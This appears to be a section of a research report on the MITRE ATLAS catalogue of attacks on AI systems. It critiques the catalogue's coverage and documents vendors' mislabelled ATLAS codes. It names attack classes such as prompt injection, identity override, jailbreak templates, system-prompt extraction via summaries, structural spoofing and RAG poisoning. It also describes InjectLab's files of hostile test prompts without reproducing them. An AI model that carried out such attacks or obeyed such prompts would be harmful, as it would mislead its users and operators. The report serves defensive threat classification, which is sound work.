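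Their account of ATLAS describes the spring 2025 release, so it leaves out the techniques for attacking agents that MITRE added that September. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to ATLAS today, though the 193 threats could still be a useful checklist for MITRE.

In *InjectLab*, Howard (2025) argues that ATLAS gives a good overall picture of AI risks but lacks detail on attacks made through language, such as identity override, in which the attacker gets the model to adopt a different identity, and ready-made jailbreak templates. To fill this gap, he built a matrix of 19 techniques under six tactics: Prompt Injection, Role Override, Execution Hijack, Identity Deception, Output Manipulation and Multi-Agent Exploitation.

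InjectLab's codes usefully include the tactic, which ATLAS technique codes don't. In PI-T004, Prompt Leakage via Summaries, the first two letters stand for the tactic. The technique's name also describes the attacker's trick, which is to ask for a summary of the instructions. The name of the nearest ATLAS entry, Extract LLM System Prompt (AML.T0056), describes only the result.

Each technique comes with a test file containing a hostile prompt, the answer a safe model should give, and an example of a bad answer. A program lists the tests and copies the chosen prompt to the clipboard for a student to paste into any chatbot. Howard modelled the files on Atomic Red Team, the library of tests for ATT&CK techniques. He could have attached ATLAS codes to such tests and added finer categories under those codes. Because he used a separate matrix instead, anyone comparing his results with a product's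 ATLAS labels has to match the two by hand.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents Cisco's competing scheme, lists gaps in ATLAS's coverage of content safety, the orchestration of agents, and attacks that combine media such as text and images. It also criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks rather than possible future ones. That description is fair, but the reliance on documented attacks is also the reason to trust the catalogue's evidence.

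MITRE has since filled some of these gaps:

| Gap | Who raised it | What ATLAS has had since |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned agent memory | Nguyen and colleagues | AML.T0080.000, announced in autumn 2025 |
| Attacks through agents' tools | Nguyen and colleagues | Several techniques, including AML.T0099 for poisoned tool data |
| Identity override | Howard | An entry on switching personas under jailbreaks, in the August 2026 release |
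| The five attacks missing from the Japanese comparison | Kiribuchi and colleagues | Unclear |
| Attacks that combine media | Cisco | Unclear |
| Content safety | Cisco | Mostly outside its subject |

The entry on personas only partly answers Howard, because he also wanted a test for each technique.

### Software that assigns the codes

Two of the nine searches were for software that assigns ATLAS codes to descriptions of attacks, and neither found any with a published accuracy figure. Such a tool would help a security team that has thousands of reports and nobody to label them.

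Researchers have tried using software to label threat reports with ATT&CK techniques, and it is difficult. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) had people label 2,076 sentences from 83 real reports, then tested freely available language models on them. The models reached an F1 score of 0.22, or 0.32 when they could look up relevant material first. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when software assigns wrong techniques or misses right ones. The human labellers didn't always agree with each other. Their agreement score was 0.68, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

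A scheme that competes with ATLAS produced a much better result. *SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker wrote the text. One class is structural spoofing, where the text imitates a more trusted source, such as the operator's own instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 8,663 attack texts for the paper and quoted the words that supported each label. On a sample of 300, its labels matched a human's with an F1 of 0.97 for the six classes and 0.92 for the narrower techniques.

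The two studies differ too much for the gap between 0.32 and 0.92 to show that ATT&CK is a worse scheme. Ryan's team used weaker models, 114 techniques and prose about attacks, while Damianakis and Psounis used a leading model, 34 techniques and the attack texts themselves. Damianakis and Psounis's only human labeller was their paper's first author, who knew exactly what each category meant. Their result still suggests that a language model could assign ATLAS codes to prompts fairly well if somebody wrote equally clear rules.

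Clear rules would matter a lot for ATLAS because several of its entries are similar. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) tested 29 methods for finding ATT&CK techniques in reports and checked whether techniques with similar descriptions cause mistakes. ATLAS would be a hard case for such methods because it has two entries on extracting system prompts and several on poisoned tools.

A developer would also need reliable examples to train on. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) describes a classifier that matches software vulnerabilities to ATT&CK techniques. It was trained only on matches made by experts, because automatically derived ones were less trustworthy. A public website now runs the classifier and marks its suggestions as unverified. ATLAS has a few dozen case studies with expert labels, which are enough for a small test but probably too few for training.

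### Which findings need ATLAS codes?

Most of the eleven papers would lose nothing if the ATLAS codes were removed. The Japanese guide would lose a helpful table but none of its explanations. Rahi and colleagues' findings on healthcare attacks would stand, because they come from ATT&CK and other sources, but the part on clinical AI would rest only on their own inferences. The study of 26 attacks depends on ATLAS the most, though it relies on MITRE's accounts of the attacks at least as much as on the codes.

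There is more research on ATT&CK than on ATLAS, and it uses the framework's codes more. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* covers work in which researchers labelled network detection rules with ATT&CK techniques and built graphs of the paths an attacker could take through a company. ATT&CK is several years older than ATLAS, and its users have far more attacks to study.

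ATLAS may lack labelled data. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set of attack categories, so researchers have to relabel datasets before comparing them. The same label can also cover very different collections of attacks. Structural spoofing appeared in 76% of the sampled attacks from a contest where people adapted to live defences, but in only 35% of the attacks in ordinary test sets, and either collection could be labelled with the ATLAS code for prompt injection, AML.T0051. ATLAS does have a category for structural spoofing, which NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's entry on prompt injection lack.

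*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models independently sort 6,639 AI incidents using OWASP's list, and treated cases where the models disagreed as less certain. The same method would work with ATLAS techniques.

A smaller study could come first, using the labelled attack texts that Damianakis and Psounis have publicly released. Two people could independently assign ATLAS codes to a few hundred of them, which would show how often careful readers choose the same code for prompt injection, jailbreaks and system prompt extraction. Developers could then compare their software's results with how often the human readers agreed.

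## Are the identifiers used correctly and consistently?

An ATLAS identifier works as shared vocabulary only if writers and readers take it to mean the same attack. At least one company uses AML.T0025 differently from MITRE. Akamai, which sells web and security services, labels it "Exfiltration via AI Model" and uses it for sensitive data that someone submits to an AI tool. In MITRE's July 2026 data file, AML.T0025 is "Exfiltration via Cyber Means", the theft of AI models or other information by ordinary hacking.

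The two meanings call for different responses. Akamai is mainly concerned with employees who paste company data into tools such as ChatGPT, often through personal accounts that the company can't monitor. A company could respond with clearer rules or with software that inspects what people paste. If a hacker has copied a model from a server, the company has to find the intruder. A security team that received only the code wouldn't know which response was needed. The employee isn't an attacker, so no ATLAS technique really fits that case.

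### Fifteen labels against the official names

The table below compares 15 labels with the names in MITRE's July file. The labels come from Akamai, Vectra AI's explainer, and the MITRE ATLAS page of an open threat-modelling specification by a developer called grokify. These sources are examples of how people use the codes, and only MITRE's file counts as an authority. Small differences in wording count as correct.

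The sample is hand-picked, and two of the sources were included because of a known mistake, so the share of wrong labels is not a reliable estimate of the error rate among ATLAS users in general.

| Source | Identifier | Label given | Official name | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai | AML.T0025 | Exfiltration via AI Model | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | No |
| Akamai | AML.T0051 | Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection | Yes |
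| Akamai | AML.T0098 | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | The same | Yes |
| Akamai | AML.T0100 | AI Agent Clickbait | The same | Yes |
| grokify | AML.T0024 | Prompt Injection | Exfiltration via AI Inference API | No |
| grokify | AML.T0025 | Model Extraction | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | No |
| grokify | AML.T0044 | Backdoor Attack | Full AI Model Access | No |
| grokify | AML.T0020 | Data Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | Yes |
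| grokify | AML.T0043 | Adversarial Examples | Craft Adversarial Data | Yes |
| Vectra AI | AML.T0051.001 | Direct prompt injection | Indirect | No |
| Vectra AI | AML.T0051.002 | Indirect prompt injection | Triggered | No |
| Vectra AI | AML.T0060 | RAG poisoning | Publish Hallucinated Entities | No |
| Vectra AI | AML.T0051 | Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection | Yes |
| Vectra AI | AML.T0020 | Poison Training Data | Training Data Poisoning | Yes |
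| Vectra AI | AML.T0096 | AI Service API | The same | Yes |

Seven of the 15 labels are wrong. AML.T0025 has three different meanings in this small sample. One comes from grokify, which uses it for an attacker who reconstructs a model by sending it questions, but the ATLAS code for that attack is AML.T0024.002.

The mistakes in grokify's specification matter most because it is meant for software. Its sample record in STIX, the standard exchange format, is named "Prompt Injection" but has the code AML.T0024 and links to MITRE's entry for that code, which is about getting private information out of a model. A person who follows the link will see the mismatch, but a program that sorts records by code will file the prompt injection under data theft, possibly without anyone noticing. Anyone who builds a threat model from the sample will repeat the mistake.

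MITRE created AML.T0024 in May 2021, more than two years before it added prompt injection to the catalogue, so an old edition of ATLAS can't explain this use of the identifier.

Vectra AI seems to have got its prompt injection identifiers wrong by counting from one. ATLAS numbers its sub-techniques from .000, while ATT&CK starts at .001. For example, Application Access Token is AML.T0091.000 in ATLAS and T1550.001 in ATT&CK, so people used to ATT&CK could easily be off by one. A supplier using Vectra AI's numbering would report a direct injection as AML.T0051.001, and a customer using MITRE's would look for the attack in the wrong place.

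The label for AML.T0060 was probably meant for AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning. In RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), a model looks up documents before it answers. An attacker poisons this process by planting false or hostile text in those documents. AML.T0060 instead covers an attacker who creates a software package or website that a model had made up.

### Tactic codes are worse

Of the 15 tactic codes Vectra AI lists, 13 are wrong. Only those for Execution and Persistence match MITRE's. The company seems to have numbered the tactics in the order an attack unfolds, but MITRE's codes don't follow that order. For example, Vectra AI gives AML.TA0010 as Discovery, which means exploring a system after getting in, but in MITRE's file it is Exfiltration, which means stealing data. An analyst using Vectra AI's list could believe that an attacker was still exploring when the data had already been stolen.

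The list also leaves out Lateral Movement, the newest tactic, and gives its code, AML.TA0015, to Command and Control. All four tactic codes in grokify's specification are wrong, and the codes for AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging are swapped.

### A check that would catch most of this

All 15 technique codes in the table exist in the July file, so a program that checked only for invalid codes would find no errors. To catch the wrong labels, it would also have to compare the names. An exact comparison would flag 12 of the 15 labels, including all seven wrong ones and five harmless variations such as "Data Poisoning". Somebody could separate the two groups in a few minutes, which seems like little work for a company that is about to publish a table or build codes into a product.

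This check is possible only because all three sources print a name beside each code. From the codes alone, nobody could tell that grokify used AML.T0024 for prompt injection.

Even when vendors give the correct name for a code, they don't always use the code correctly. Akamai describes AML.T0051 as malicious instructions hidden in content that a model processes, but that is indirect injection, which has the more precise code AML.T0051.001. Vectra AI files jailbreaks under AML.T0051, although ATLAS has a separate code for them, AML.T0054.

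The official file has faults of its own, beyond those already mentioned:

- The entry on obtaining generative AI tools (AML.T0016.002) has a piece of leftover template code where a link should be.
- AI Service Proxies (AML.T0008.005), which covers companies that resell access to AI models, links to the same ATT&CK code as Serverless (AML.T0008.004). The link fits only the second.
- The entry on using stolen session cookies (AML.T0091.001) has Predictive AI as its only platform, although its description mentions chat histories and the control panels of AI agents. A user who filters for Agentic AI will miss it.

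Software that imports the file also imports these mistakes, so people who made no errors themselves will spread some wrong data.

### Old names under the same codes

Other labels used to be correct. The first two examples in the table come from an older copy of the ATLAS data that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts for MISP.

| Identifier | Older name | Name in July 2026 |
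|---|---|---|
| AML.T0015 | Evade ML Model | Evade AI Model |
| AML.T0031 | Erode ML Model Integrity | Erode AI Model Integrity |
| AML.T0020 | Poison Training Data | Training Data Poisoning |
| AML.T0053 | LLM Plugin Compromise | AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The first three changes won't confuse a human reader, but they can cause a search by name to miss results. MITRE itself still uses the old name for AML.T0020, "Poison Training Data", in one description in the July file.

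The change to AML.T0053 affects its meaning. The old name, "Plugin Compromise", sounds as if the attacker has broken into the plug-in. The current entry covers an attacker who gets an agent to use a tool, which may itself be working perfectly. Someone who relied on the label in an old report might waste time looking for a tampered plug-in.

MITRE renamed LLM Plugin Compromise in September 2025, in the same release that added Modify AI Agent Configuration. Vectra AI's table of tactics includes the new technique but still uses the old name for LLM Plugin Compromise, so it doesn't match any single release.

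A code can also disappear. The MITRE ATLAS entry in ai-era, a small online reference, lists T0019 as a reference point for judging supply-chain security. The July file's list of techniques no longer includes AML.T0019, which was the code for Publish Poisoned Datasets. That technique is now a sub-technique of AML.T0115. ai-era also leaves off the "AML." prefix, as Elastic once did, and puts T0051 in the same list as T1612, which has the form of an ATT&CK code.

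### How one count ended up on two releases

Some sources also give outdated totals. Vectra AI lists 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies for v5.1.0, released in November 2025. ai-era and the AI-testing company LatticeFlow, on its MITRE / ATLAS page, give the same four numbers for v5.4.0, released in February 2026.

They can hardly both be right. The July file has 12 techniques with creation dates between 25 November and 30 January, including Escape to Host, which Vectra AI and ai-era both list as new in v5.4.0. Another 82 techniques in the file have creation dates of 5 November or earlier, which makes 94. The February release therefore probably had at least ten more techniques than the two later sources report.

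Copying is the likely cause. The ai-era entry on MITRE ATLAS warns that its version numbers and counts come mainly from Vectra AI, and it advises readers to check them with MITRE. It also says ATLAS added 18 techniques in the first quarter of 2026. Vectra AI gives the same number for the growth from 66 to 84 in autumn 2025, so ai-era probably assigned it to the wrong quarter. LatticeFlow doesn't name a source for its figures. Someone who found "84 techniques" on three websites might mistake them for independent counts, though all three may come from one vendor.

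Readers also can't tell from a total which release it belongs to. ATLAS had 16 tactics in MITRE's June 2021 notes and 16 again in July 2026, so "16 tactics" in an undated article could be five years old or current.

Research papers age in the same way, as with the 2026 coverage score from Nguyen and colleagues, which rests on the spring 2025 release.

### A link to a tactic that MITRE has split

Changes to ATT&CK also affect ATLAS. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion (TA0005) into Stealth and Defense Impairment. In the July file, the ATLAS tactic Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007) still links to TA0005, which no longer has that name. The ATLAS record dates from April 2025, and nobody has updated it since.

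It is unclear which of the two new tactics kept the code TA0005. Stealth would suit the ATLAS definition, which is about avoiding detection by AI-enabled security software. But some attacks in ATLAS do more than avoid detection. For example, Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) covers flaws that let an attacker disable security software, which sounds more like Defense Impairment. A link to only one of the two tactics therefore can't fit both kinds of attack.

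This has a limited practical effect. Suppose a bank uses the link to show ATLAS alerts on its ATT&CK chart. If an attacker switched off the bank's security software, the alert could appear under Stealth, leaving the Defense Impairment column empty. The bank might then conclude that its defences were all still running. MITRE could fix this by splitting the ATLAS tactic as well, or by linking each technique to the tactic that fits it.

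### Measuring how far two tables agree

Wrong labels are easy to find because there is an official answer. It is harder to tell whether two careful people would choose the same codes. One way is to compare tables that link OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications to ATLAS. For each risk:

**overlap = identifiers that both tables use ÷ all different identifiers that either table uses**

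An overlap of 100% means the two tables have exactly the same codes for that risk, and 0% means they share none.

Prompt injection, LLM01 in OWASP's list, is the best risk to test. Vectra AI links it to AML.T0051. grokify's specification has only one sample entry for it, which uses AML.T0024. OWASP's own list of related frameworks has AML.T0051.000, AML.T0051.001 and AML.T0054. The guide for Japan's AI Safety Institute doesn't use OWASP's categories, but its row for prompt injection has AML.T0051, AML.T0054, AML.T0056 and AML.T0070.

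| Comparison for prompt injection | Shared ÷ all | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI and grokify | 0 ÷ 2 | 0% |
| Vectra AI and OWASP, exact codes | 0 ÷ 4 | 0% |
| Vectra AI and OWASP, with sub-techniques counted as AML.T0051 | 1 ÷ 2 | 50% |
| OWASP and the Japanese guide, counted the same way | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |

The first 0% is entirely due to a wrong code in grokify's entry. Vectra AI and grokify both meant the ATLAS technique for prompt injection, so with the right code the overlap would be 1 ÷ 1, or 100%.

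Vectra AI and OWASP differ mostly in how specific their codes are. Vectra AI uses a single code, AML.T0051, which includes both of OWASP's codes for direct and indirect injection, so counting sub-techniques under their parent raises the overlap from 0% to 50%. The two still disagree about jailbreaks, which OWASP lists separately and Vectra AI treats as part of AML.T0051.

The Japanese guide includes everything in OWASP's entry and adds system prompt extraction and the poisoning of documents that a model looks up. OWASP's 2025 list has separate categories for leaked system prompts and for weaknesses in document retrieval. This difference comes from how broadly each author defines prompt injection, and both may understand the ATLAS codes correctly.

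Two tables can also disagree because they use different editions of OWASP's list. Vectra AI links LLM03 to AML.T0020, data poisoning, which is correct for the first edition. In the 2025 edition, LLM03 is about supply chains, so a newer table would probably link it to AML.T0010, AI Supply Chain Compromise. The overlap for LLM03 would then be 0 ÷ 2, or 0%, even though both links were correct for their editions.

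The formula also penalizes short lists. If each table has one code for a risk, the overlap can only be 0% or 100%. If one table has one code and the other has four, the overlap can't exceed 25%, even when the single code is an excellent choice. A useful measurement would need two full tables for the same edition and the same ATLAS release, and it should report the number of codes behind each risk's figure.

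A low overlap across all ten risks would be a good reason not to convert OWASP findings into ATLAS codes automatically. A company's count of AML.T0054 could rise or fall when it changed from one table to another, even if the attacks stayed the same. But a low figure wouldn't prove that people misunderstand the ATLAS definitions, since they may only disagree about what an OWASP category includes. A high figure could also mislead, because one author may have copied the other's table, as ai-era copied Vectra AI's counts.

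### ATT&CK has the same problem and people still use it

Security teams use ATT&CK every day, even though its labels are applied inconsistently too. In the study of endpoint-detection rules by Virkud and colleagues, different products often gave the same threat different ATT&CK labels. ATT&CK's codes also change. Version 19 merged T1562.001 into a new technique, T1685, according to Hermes Codex, an anonymous security site. Other websites' ATT&CK totals also become outdated. Vectra AI lists 14 tactics and at least 196 techniques, while the Enterprise section of MITRE's version 20 has 15 and 227.

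The reply holds up well for work inside a single organisation. A bank that always records direct prompt injection as AML.T0051.001 is using the wrong code, but it can still count these attacks and see whether they are increasing, because its staff know what they mean by the code. If the bank sends the code to somebody who follows MITRE's numbering, that person will misread it.

The reply is also fair where labels differ because of judgement, as when Elastic and Splunk put their nslookup rules under different tactics. But AML.T0024 isn't prompt injection and AML.T0044 isn't a backdoor under any reading of MITRE's definitions, so the reply doesn't justify those labels.

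ATT&CK also makes outdated codes easier to replace. In its release notes for version 19, MITRE names the replacement for entries it has revoked. In the section on industrial systems, for example, Hardcoded Credentials became a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. MITRE also publishes a machine-readable changelog, so a team can update many of its old codes with a script. The July ATLAS list has no entry pointing from AML.T0019 to AML.T0115. MITRE could fix this by keeping withdrawn codes in the file and adding the replacement to each one.
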